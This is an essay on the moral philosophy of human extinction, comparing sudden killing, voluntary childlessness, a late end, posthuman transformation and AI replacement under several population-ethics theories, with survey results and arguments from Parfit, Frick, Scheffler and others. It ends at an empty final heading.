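# Human extinction now, human extinction later, and posthuman futures: how they compare morally

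## What is being compared

Human extinction is the end of the human species. Moral philosophers ask whether it would be bad, what would be bad about it, and whether it would be wrong to cause or allow it. The subject is young, and the philosopher Émile Torres gives two reasons why in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025). For most of Western history, people believed that nature formed a complete chain of beings from which no link could go missing, and Christians expected the world to end in eternal life for believers. On either belief, humanity could not disappear. Georges Cuvier and others discredited the idea of the chain in the early 1800s, Christianity declined among the educated soon afterwards, and extinction became thinkable. Even so, by Torres's account, philosophers have explored the range of possible views systematically only since about 2015.

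Two people can both say they oppose human extinction and still want opposite futures. One wants *Homo sapiens* to survive. The other wants humans to turn themselves into something far more capable, or to build machines that will replace them, and would not mind if the last ordinary human died once that was done. Both are sincere, because the second person counts these successors as humanity too. Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what would count as extinction and which part of it is bad. "Meaningless" is too strong, since both people would want to stop an asteroid, though their agreement may go no further.

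### Stages and kinds of extinction

Going Extinct is the process or event by which humanity dies out, including any suffering and early deaths it involves. Being Extinct is the state afterwards, in which no humans exist. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying but be indifferent to no longer existing, or may dread both.

Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes, but the first is thinking only of the suffering and early deaths of about 8 billion people, while the second is also thinking of everyone who would now never be born. The astronomer Carl Sagan put their number at 500 trillion if humanity lasts another 10 million years. If a pandemic spared a few thousand people, enough to start again, the first person would think it nearly as bad as extinction, but the second would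 think it far less bad. They would therefore spend money differently, since the second has a reason to move resources from ordinary medicine to preventing the few disasters that could kill everybody.

Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves none. A pandemic that killed everyone and left no successors would be both. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes a case of terminal extinction without final extinction, in which people edit their genes over a generation or two, connect their brains to the internet and stop ageing, after which the remaining members of the old species die out. The new beings are posthumans. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them and has capacities far beyond any present human's. It might stay healthy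 for centuries, or reason and remember far better than anyone can now.

Torres uses "successor" for anything that comes after us, even a powerful AI that was given the goal of making paperclips and killed everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. That extinction would be terminal but not final, because the AI would remain. Torres therefore adds normative extinction, in which humanity has successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. This category is useful, but unlike the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, which a biologist could establish, normative extinction can't be established without first deciding what successors ought to be like.

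### What "humanity" means

Whether humanity has died out also depends on what humanity is. The simplest answer is that humanity is all the living members of *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last of them dies. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that this biological definition captures what people care about. She describes cases in which the species survives but, she suspects, most people would say that humanity was over. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In Hell on Earth, every human leads a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government.

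If they are right, perhaps humanity consists of abilities, achievements and flourishing. Finneron-Burns imagines that people upload their minds to computers, or that AI becomes conscious. Such beings could make discoveries, have a culture and enjoy their lives, so humanity in this sense would continue without human bodies. She rejects that result and combines the two ideas, defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that it can matter to us that our own kind has these capacities, even though it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos who has them. On her account, intelligent life that continues without humans is no better than human extinction.

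Her definition fits many people's reactions to the cases, but it implies that humanity is extinct in Hell on Earth even though billions of people are alive, some of whom may have descendants with better lives. It seems clearer to say that humanity has survived and that its survival is a misfortune. Finneron-Burns sees the same choice in the work of the philosopher Johann Frick, who wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state". Flourishing may be part of what humanity is, or it may only be what makes humanity worth preserving.

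Much of the writing on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's whole long-term potential, uses "humanity" in a wider sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he sees nothing to suggest that the boundaries of a biological species track what we have reason to value. Toby Ord, in the book *The Precipice*, includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, because what is special about humans for Ord's purposes is that they respond to moral reasons. These definitions are close but not identical. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we are gone. That species would fit Bostrom's definition even though we had not given rise to it. Bostrom has written elsewhere that such a species would not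 strictly belong to humanity's future, so Ord's wording is closer to what both of them mean.

### Five outcomes

Five test outcomes make the comparison concrete. Each fixes some facts and leaves others open.

- Sudden killing: some catastrophe kills everyone alive next year. Nobody consents, and nothing takes humanity's place. How much people suffer first is open.
- Childless end: people freely stop having children, and the last person dies in about a century. Nobody forces anyone, nobody dies early, and there are no successors. How the last generation feels about its position is open.
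- Late end: humanity lives well for a million years and then ends without successors. The manner of its ending is open, so anyone who wants to test whether timing matters has to compare it with an early end of the same kind.
- Transformation: over some centuries our descendants become posthuman, until no *Homo sapiens* is left. Nobody kills anyone to bring this about, and the posthumans live on.
- Replacement: artificial beings that did not grow out of human individuals take over, and humans die out. Whether the humans die by violence or dwindle peacefully is open, and so is whether the artificial beings are conscious.

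The sentence "humanity has died out" can now be tested against each outcome, once the outcome has run its course.

| Outcome | *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Ord: humans and moral agents they give rise to | Finneron-Burns: human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden killing | True | True | True | True |
| Childless end | True | True | True | True |
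| Late end | True | True | True | True |
| Transformation | True | False | False | True |
| Replacement | True | False | False only if the artificial beings are moral agents | True |

All the definitions classify the first three outcomes the same way but differ over transformation and replacement. Finneron-Burns applies hers to uploads and AI, and her verdict on transformation follows from her use of "human" for *Homo sapiens* alone. The replacement row is awkward for Bostrom, because even the paperclip maker is intelligent and comes from Earth. But the definition of existential risk that goes with this sense of "humanity" also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. On that definition, a world of paperclips would be a catastrophe, though not extinction. No definition of a species can settle whether the people in transformation have survived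 in some deeper sense, because that is a question about identity.

The ambiguity also arises in public debate. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", and many leading figures in the industry signed it. Torres argued that some notable signatories meant something different from what newspaper readers would suppose. On this account, they cared about final and normative extinction, and would accept or welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right successors took over. Torres's article shows that prominent writers on the subject, including Bostrom and Ord, do use the wide sense. It gives much less evidence of what a typical signatory meant, and Torres grants that not all of them share the outlook. The ambiguity matters mainly for machines to which humans might willingly hand over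 the world, since people on every side would want to prevent an AI from killing everyone against their will.

### Three positions on what is bad about extinction

Torres sorts views about the badness of extinction into three positions, which differ in what they add to what Torres calls the consensus view. According to this view, human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. Nearly everyone accepts this, including most people who would like humanity to die out.

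On the equivalence view, extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that Going Extinct is. A catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people, and stops getting worse once the last person dies. Sudden killing is then about as bad as anything could be, while the childless end is not bad at all unless loneliness or despair makes the last generation suffer. The late end is bad only if the people alive at the time die badly. Transformation, as described, harms nobody. Replacement may be a massacre or a quiet decline, and how bad or wrong it is depends on which.

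On the further-loss view, Being Extinct is a loss beyond the harm of Going Extinct, so the badness jumps when the last person dies. Suddenly killing everyone is worse than the deaths alone would make it, and extinction through childlessness is bad even if everyone is content with it. Extinction in a million years is still a loss if more good years could have followed, but a million of them have already happened by then. Whether transformation or replacement involves the same loss depends on what is lost. It might be the happiness of future people, whose absence only some theories of population ethics count as a loss, or it might be science and art, or human life as such. Successors might provide the first two but not the third.

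Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, a 2025 Truthdig essay by Torres, divides them by the kind of extinction they want. Some, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere, want final extinction to end suffering or spare the natural world. For them, the childless end is the best of the five outcomes. Most of them condemn sudden killing, although they prefer the empty world that follows it to one with people in it. The late end would let humans exist for a million years longer than they want, and after transformation or replacement, the successors may continue the harm. Other pro-extinctionists want something better to succeed *Homo sapiens*. They welcome transformation and replacement, provided that the successors are worthy, and regard every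 outcome without successors as a tragedy.

Torres also uses the term "extinction neutralism" for the attitude of people who do not care whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans arrive. The Truthdig essay treats this as pro-extinctionism in practice, on the grounds that posthumans would have better uses for the resources humans consume. That is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and someone could be neutral about the survival of the species while expecting posthumans to leave humans alone.

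A more serious weakness of the scheme is that one person can fall under two of its headings. A transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to take humans beyond their present nature, typically holds a further-loss view of final extinction, on which dying out without successors would be an enormous further loss. If the same person hopes that posthumans will supplant *Homo sapiens*, Torres also counts them as a pro-extinctionist about terminal extinction. Both labels are accurate, but they are informative only with the kind of extinction specified.

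Torres has applied the three positions to extinction by artificial superintelligence in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*, which has also published a reply, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026). Vilaça agrees that the topic is relevant but objects that Torres's reasoning needs correction at several points, and lists "bundle of fallacies" among the reply's keywords. The criticism concerns how Torres argues, but the three positions are definitions, so a reader can use them without accepting Torres's arguments or sharing Torres's preference for a qualified equivalence view.

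### Worse outcomes and wrong acts

Which outcome is worse is a separate question from which acts are wrong. If an asteroid kills everyone, the outcome may be the worst in history although nobody has done anything wrong. Finneron-Burns's earlier article *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. She argues that only the last two, which existing people would suffer, count under contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. So a contractualist can find nothing wrong in the childless end and still think that a world with people in it would have been better. Most pro-extinctionists, by contrast, think that a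 world without humans would be better but that it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

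## What population ethics says about people who would never exist

Anyone who holds the further-loss view has to explain what is lost when the last person dies. One answer is the happiness of everyone who would have lived later. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

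Parfit's reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If 1% of people survive, almost all of human history may still lie ahead. He expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would regret the lost happiness, and from people who care little about sums of happiness but would regret the lost science, art and moral progress. The utilitarians' reason holds only if it is a loss when happy people never exist, and population ethics is largely a dispute about that premise.

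### What the public thinks

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. The researchers replaced his wars with "a catastrophe" that kills 80% or 100% of the population, choosing 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked these two outcomes and no catastrophe from best to worst. In nearly every group, a large majority put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

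| Version of the question | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

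Parfit was right about what most people think. The result is more striking with 80% killed instead of 99%, because the second gap, between that catastrophe and extinction, then contains a fifth of all deaths, and recovery is easier to believe in. Both changes should have made people more likely to share his own view that the second gap is the greater one.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The results of the zebra and sterility versions, which draw less attention to the victims, fit that explanation, although the sterility effect was not statistically significant in the US. But among people who were reminded that only extinction would end humanity's future, half the British and 61% of the Americans still thought the first gap greater. They can hardly have overlooked the future, so perhaps they don't count the absence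 of future people as a loss. In a separate survey by the same team, 183 Americans rated whether adding a happy person to the world makes it better, and their average was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint.

The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. Participants were told that the future would be very long and free of war, crime and sadness, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have been moved by the loss of culture, like the second of Parfit's groups.

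The US and student samples were the team's own replications. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked a simpler question instead of repeating the three-way comparison: would extinction within 100 years be bad, good or neither? In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66–70% said bad, 7–9% said good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. So most people do think extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths, even if few rank the gaps as Parfit did.

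### An example for every theory

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and that, if humanity survives, 10 billion more will live in each of the next 10,000 centuries, or 100 trillion in all. Suppose also that a life is worth living if its lifetime score is above 0, and that a full life today scores 80. If everyone alive now is suddenly killed, their lives are cut short and score 40 on average. If people instead stop having children, the 8 billion all reach 80, assuming that nobody minds belonging to the last generation. If extinction comes only after the 10,000 centuries, the 8 billion and the 100 trillion all reach 80. The scores are invented, and whether future lives would really be good is a question for later.

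### Adding up well-being

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime well-being. If n people ever live, and w₁ is the first person's well-being, then

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The dead add the same amount to all three outcomes, so they don't affect the comparison. Without them, sudden killing scores 320 billion, the childless end 640 billion and the late end about 8,000 trillion. The difference between the late end and the childless end is about 25,000 times the difference between the childless end and sudden killing. A total utilitarian must therefore regard peaceful, voluntary extinction as almost as bad an outcome as sudden killing. The argument about "astronomical waste", the value lost while humanity delays settling space, also relies on sums like these.

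The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In the example, 9 quadrillion lives with a score of 1 would be better than the late end.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks we may actually face such a choice. Human civilisation displaces wild animals, and populations of land vertebrate species have fallen by an average of 28% in forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, and enough of them would live without us, a total utilitarian might have to prefer a world of animals to a world of flourishing humans. Mogensen doesn't claim that total welfare would be higher without us, and notes that only our descendants might be able to save the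 biosphere from the brightening Sun.

The repugnant conclusion is hard to reject because a short series of plausible steps leads towards it. Parfit starts with A, a population of people with excellent lives. A+ contains the same people plus an equal number of others, out of contact with them, whose lives are worth living but less good. The extra people harm nobody, so A+ does not seem worse than A. B has as many people as A+, but all their lives are equally good. B seems better than A+ because the worse-off half has gained more than the better-off half has lost. B therefore can't be worse than A, although it has twice as many people and every one of them is worse off than anyone in A. Parfit calls this the Mere Addition Paradox. Anyone who thinks that the extra lives make A+ better than A must also rank B above A, and repeating that argument leads to the repugnant conclusion.

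One way out is to divide well-being into higher and lower goods, such that no quantity of the lower can outweigh the higher. Another is to subtract something from each life before adding. On the critical-level view, this amount is a constant c:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

An extra life improves the outcome only if its score is above c. The 8 billion exist in all three outcomes, so c doesn't affect the gap between sudden killing and the childless end. The late end gains 100 trillion × (80 − c). If c is 20, that is 6,000 trillion, and the ranking is the same as on the total view.

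The ranking changes if future lives are worth living but fall below c. With 100 trillion lives at 15, the late end is 500 trillion worse than the childless end, while sudden killing is only 320 billion worse. A million years of lives that people are glad to have would then be a far greater disaster than the death of everyone next year. Mogensen gives a more concrete example, the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. Many would be copies made for one task and exist for minutes or hours. However pleasant, each life would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

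The view also implies the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with lives of suffering than people with lives worth living. Adding a billion lives at −40 lowers the total by 60 billion, much less than adding the 100 trillion lives at 15 does. A smaller c makes this less alarming, but Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that it also makes the view more like the total view, since a large enough population with lives just above c still counts as better than any population of excellent lives.

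### Averaging well-being

On the average view, the value of an outcome is the sum divided by the number of people:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

If we leave out the dead, the average score is 40 for sudden killing and 80 for both the childless end and the late end. The late end's 100 trillion extra lives don't raise its average. If those lives scored 79, they would lower it, and the childless end would be better by this measure.

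However, population theories normally compare whole histories, so the average should include the dead. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, with an average score of 30. The averages become 30.7 for sudden killing, 33.7 for the childless end and almost 80 for the late end. The late end now has by far the highest average because it adds many happier lives to an unhappy past. It seems odd that the value of our survival should depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

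Animals may belong in the average too. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when enough beings exist whom our choices don't affect, averaging gives nearly the same rankings as some additive theory. Mogensen explains that this theory is the critical-level view, with the critical level c set at the average well-being of the unaffected beings. If most of those beings are wild animals that mostly suffer, c is negative, and adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing counts as an improvement. Parfit had objected to the same implication in his case Hell Three, where most people have dreadful lives and, on the average view, would make things better by having children who suffer slightly less.

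The sadistic conclusion applies here as well, because adding lives of suffering can lower the average less than adding good lives. If we again leave out the dead, adding a billion people at −40 to today's 8 billion lowers the average from 80 to about 67, while adding 100 trillion people at 60 lowers it to about 60.

Variable value theories compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function g(n) that rises with the number of people but eventually flattens out, so adding people matters much less when there are already many. If the dead are not counted, the late end is better than the childless end on such a theory, but perhaps only slightly, depending on how flat the function already is at 8 billion people. Like the average view, these theories imply the sadistic conclusion.

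### Counting only people who exist anyway

Many people object to all these sums. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, which in the example means the 8 billion. Sudden killing is worse for them than the other two outcomes, and neither the childless end nor the late end is worse than the other. Someone with the equivalence view would expect this ranking.

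The view has no agreed formula. The simplest version adds up the well-being of only those people who exist in every available outcome. Greaves describes a problem with this version. Suppose there are three options: humanity ends because people stop having children, a long future full of happy people, or a long future in which the same people have mediocre lives. The future people don't exist in the first option, so their well-being doesn't count, and the two long futures are equally good. But if the first option is unavailable, these people exist in every outcome, so their well-being counts and the happy future is better.

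A different version counts everyone who actually exists at some time, and no one else. If humanity lasts a million years, the people who live in that time count, and it was better that humanity lasted. If humanity stops having children, those people never exist, and nothing was lost. The ranking of the two outcomes then depends on which one happens, so the theory can't help anyone choose between them.

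Other philosophers want to minimise harm, measured by how far each person's life falls short of the best life available to that person. On this measure, sudden killing causes 320 billion units of harm and the other two outcomes cause none. But if it becomes possible to give the same 100 trillion people lives of 90, each of them loses 10 by having a life of 80. The late end, though the lives in it are the same as before, then contains 1,000 trillion units of harm and ranks below sudden killing.

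The most famous difficulty is the non-identity problem. A policy that uses up natural resources also affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, the people alive are not the ones who would have lived under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, the wasteful policy is worse for nobody. In the same way, a future with 100 trillion people at welfare level 20 is not worse for anyone than a future with 100 trillion different people at level 80. Parfit was sure there was a moral objection to such policies, but admitted he couldn't find the principle behind it. He used the name Theory X for the missing theory, which would also have to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

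### Whether suffering lives count against humanity

The procreation asymmetry combines neutrality about happy lives, on which adding one makes an outcome neither better nor worse, with the claim that adding a miserable life makes it worse. Many philosophers have thought that this favours extinction. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 100 trillion future lives scores −40. If the happy lives count for nothing, the late end contains 4 trillion units of misery with nothing to offset it. That is more than twelve times the 320 billion units that people would lose if everyone were suddenly killed, so even killing everyone would seem better than going on.

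Mogensen argues that this reasoning fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral adds up to something bad, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny. The philosopher John Broome had already shown that "neutral" cannot mean "exactly as good". If adding a person at welfare level 5 left things exactly as good as before, and so did adding the same person at level 6, the two additions would be equally good. But the second is clearly better. So if adding happy people is neutral, the resulting outcome must be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the original.

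Mogensen's example has three outcomes and up to three people, with a dash for someone who does not exist.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that two modest lives are not worse than Afryea alone. The last outcome is plausibly better than two modest lives, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. So the last outcome can't be worse than Afryea alone, even though it contains a life that is not worth living. Broome called this neutrality "greedy" because it lets happy lives cancel out something bad even though they add no value. A future with a few miserable lives among many happy ones is therefore not necessarily worse than no future.

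Greedy neutrality also cancels good things. Mogensen shows that giving Afryea one more unit of wellbeing while adding a modest life need not be an improvement, even though Afryea gains and nobody loses. This should worry anyone who hopes to combine the asymmetry with some other reason for human survival.

The same reasoning implies that the late end isn't better than sudden killing. Imagine an outcome in which the 8 billion get only 40 each, as in sudden killing, but the 100 trillion future people of the late end still come to exist and get 120 each. This seems better than the late end, since for every person who loses 40, 12,500 people gain 40. But it only adds happy lives to sudden killing, so by neutrality it isn't better than sudden killing, and the late end, which is worse, can't be better either. We can avoid this result by giving future people's gains no weight against present people's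 losses, but that leads back to theories on which a happy future and a mediocre one can be equally good. Denying that the late end is better than sudden killing seems to me a more serious problem than the repugnant conclusion, because almost everyone is certain that the late end is better.

### Where the rankings part

| View | Sudden killing | Childless end | Late end | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
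| Total | 0.32 trillion | 0.64 trillion | 8,000 trillion | Late, childless, sudden |
| Critical-level, c = 20 | 0.16 trillion | 0.48 trillion | 6,000 trillion | Late, childless, sudden |
| Average, without the dead | 40 | 80 | 80 | Childless and late tie, sudden |
| Average, with 100 billion dead at 30 | 30.7 | 33.7 | 79.95 | Late, childless, sudden |
| Only people who exist in every outcome | 0.32 trillion | 0.64 trillion | 0.64 trillion | Childless and late tie, sudden |
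| Greedy neutrality | No score | No score | No score | Childless above sudden; late not comparable with either |

On every view, sudden killing is worse than the childless end, because the same 8 billion people exist in both and all of them do at least as well in the childless end. This ranking doesn't depend on any theory about extra people. The views disagree about how the late end compares, as much about the size of the difference as about the ranking. On the total view, the childless end loses almost everything of value, whereas on the person-affecting view it loses nothing.

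Further work is unlikely to produce a theory that satisfies everyone. Greaves describes a series of impossibility theorems, each proving that no theory can meet a certain set of requirements that all look compelling. One such set requires a theory to avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions and never treat inequality as good. All the existing theorems include avoiding the repugnant conclusion, or something close to it, among their requirements. Some philosophers therefore accept that conclusion and attribute the intuition against it to bias. Similar theorems hold for what people ought to choose, so the problem remains even if we stop ranking outcomes as better or worse.

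### What survives uncertainty between the views

Someone who can't decide between the theories might weight each one's verdict by the probability that it is correct. Any such weighting would still rank sudden killing as worse than the childless end, because it is worse under every theory.

The late end also stays on top for someone who is torn between the total view and a critical-level view, as long as future lives are good enough. If p is the probability of the total view, an extra life with well-being w has an expected value of

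p × w + (1 − p) × (w − c) = w − (1 − p)c

This person should act as if the critical level were (1 − p)c. If p is 60% and c is 20, that level is 8. Future lives at 80 are well above it, but the person should treat a future of lives at 5 as bad, even though they think the total view is more likely to be true. Mogensen finds this disturbing, and notes that no plausible theory of this additive kind has a negative critical level that could offset the positive one.

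Inequality supports the same conclusion, since some theories treat it as bad and none that Mogensen knows of treats it as good. How much it matters depends on how we measure it. One measure adds up the gaps between every pair of people, so a thousand people, one at 10 and the rest at 20, are more unequal than two people at 10 and 20. The Gini coefficient divides that sum by the square of the population and by average well-being, which makes the two people more unequal. Mogensen is very unsure which measure is right. One drawback of simply adding up the gaps is that even slight inequality would outweigh any amount of happiness in a large enough population, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population while happiness grows only in proportion to it.

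It is much less settled whether someone who leans towards the average view should prefer the late end to the childless end. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, argue that as the number of lives at stake grows, the total and critical-level views come to dominate the decision, even for someone who thinks those views unlikely. The stakes rise with every extra life on the total view, but they are limited on the average view because extra people, however many, cannot move the average past their own level of wellbeing. Greaves and Ord accordingly describe the continuation of humanity as extremely important on the total view and a matter of relative indifference on the average view.

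Mogensen points out that the argument needs an exchange rate between the theories that doesn't vary with population size. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have proposed a different method, which rescales the theories so that each has equal influence on the choice at hand. With only two options, the stakes are then the same for every theory. Suppose someone is 60% confident in the average view and 40% confident in the total view, leaves out the dead, and expects future lives to score 79. A fixed exchange rate then favours the late end if there are enough future lives, while rescaling favours the childless end. Both calculations assume the same future, so the case for a vast human future can depend on a technical choice about how to compare theories.

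Greedy neutrality is even harder to include, because it gives the late end no score to multiply by a probability. MacAskill and colleagues would supply the missing structure so that the calculation can go ahead, while Christian Tarsney would discard the extra information in the more precise theories. Someone who takes neutrality seriously can be sure that sudden killing is worse than the childless end, but may have no determinate answer about whether either is worse than humanity lasting another million years.

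## Reasons for humanity to continue apart from future happiness

Someone who sees no reason to create happy people may still regret humanity ending because people stop having children, even though nobody dies early in that case. Mogensen notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will live on after them. The absence of these later people could be a loss even if their happiness is no reason to create them, because humanity itself may be worth preserving, or because the projects of the living and the dead may depend on them.

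Even people who value future happiness have a reason to look beyond it. Owen Clifton points out in a 2025 paper (abstract posted by Queen's University) that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. Yet losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, which is hard to explain if only the sum of happiness matters.

### Humanity as something worth preserving

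Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends the idea that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and contrasts this with the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. On Frick's view, as Fanciullo (2024) sets it out in *Why prevent human extinction?*, humanity is valuable in the way that wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures are. Anyone who responds appropriately to such value is disposed to ensure that the valuable thing survives, so we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity does. Frick grants that very bad future lives could outweigh or cancel this reason.

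This reason to preserve humanity doesn't require that anyone benefit. People can want to save a dying language without thinking that its future speakers will be happier than if they spoke another. The reason also doesn't require a vast population, since a few million flourishing people might preserve humanity as well as 10 billion would.

It is less clear that valuing humanity means wanting it to continue. A painting survives if we protect it, but humanity survives only if people keep creating new people. We also value individuals for their own sake, but we don't infer that we must replace them when they die. Perhaps valuing humanity only requires treating its members well for as long as there are any. Frick's best answer is that humanity is more like a culture than a person. A culture also lasts only by gaining new members, and people who value one normally want it to last.

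Greedy neutrality, on which adding happy people can cancel out something good, also poses a challenge to Frick's reason. The late end contains 100 trillion extra happy lives as well as the continued existence of humanity. If adding those lives is neutral in the greedy sense, the late end may not be better than the childless end, however valuable humanity is. One possible response is to be neutral about reasons instead of about value. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, counts Frick among the philosophers who hold that the goodness of possible lives is no reason to create them. That view is compatible with a different reason to make sure that somebody exists, but it doesn't settle which outcome is better.

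### What the living need from later people

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) starts from what we already care about. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks many activities would then seem less worth doing, such as cancer research, which may take a long time to succeed and benefits large numbers of people over a long period. Researchers do this work now although they may die before anyone finds a cure, so the death of everyone else threatens their motivation in a way that their own death doesn't.

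Part of our horror at the asteroid is about the early deaths of people we love. To remove that part, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live a full life, but most people sink into apathy, and even sex loses its appeal. Apart from the fact that nobody chose it, this is the childless end. Scheffler's argument runs roughly as follows:

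1. If people learned that humanity was about to die out in this way, they would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.
2. They would think that the activities had really become less valuable. They wouldn't see a drug that made them falsely believe in a human future as a solution.
3. If they are right, the value of much of what we do now depends on whether people will live after us.
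4. We want what we do to be valuable, so we have a reason to want later people to exist.

Scheffler calls the first claim the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. He allows for exceptions. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a great deal. He is also unsure whether intellectual work would really lose its value or whether people would only think so.

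That uncertainty affects what kind of loss extinction is. If people would despair but their activities would be as valuable as before, the harm is the last generation's distress. That distress is part of Going Extinct, so someone with the equivalence view can count it. But if the activities would lose value, Being Extinct is bad for people who exist anyway, even if they die without learning that humanity will end. Being Extinct could then be a loss on a person-affecting theory, even if people who never exist are given no weight.

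There is little evidence for the conjecture. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that people would stop caring about what they value for its own sake. Scheffler admits that he is speculating and that novelists have no special authority. He considers whether people in the infertile world might be reacting only to the shock of their changed prospects, or to the fear of growing old with nobody to care for them. He replies that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start, and that robot carers wouldn't make everyone calm about the end of humanity. Both replies are also guesses. People who had chosen not to have children might react differently from people who had discovered that they couldn't.

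Scheffler also says that he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only human on Earth. Many people would agree, but perhaps only because they are afraid of being alone.

A bigger problem for Scheffler's argument is that humanity will certainly end one day, and hardly anyone minds. In the film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler asks why this is funny, if the end of humanity soon after Alvy's death might be a serious reason not to bother. He answers that we need humanity to survive only for "a healthy and indefinitely long period after our own deaths". He isn't sure we have a reason for drawing the line there, and suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years. This weakens his argument, because if our calm about the distant end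 isn't evidence of what is valuable, our despair about a near end may not be either.

The difficulty is smaller for practical projects. A cure for cancer is useful only if there are patients for some time after its discovery, but there don't have to be patients forever, so it makes sense to mind humanity ending in a century but not in a billion years. Scheffler is convincing about work of this kind, but less so about reading a novel or eating a good meal, which don't obviously depend on later people.

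Scheffler's later book, *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), gives a broader account based on reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. We have an interest in our own activities keeping their value, we love humanity, we want the particular things we value to last, and we depend on later generations as they depend on us. In a review, Greaves says that Scheffler finds the broadly utilitarian account misleading because it suggests that we care about the future only out of moral duty, and that sympathy is what moves us. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler also recognises reasons that come from the value of humanity itself and don't depend on our attachments, which brings part of his view close to Frick's.

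### Unfinished business

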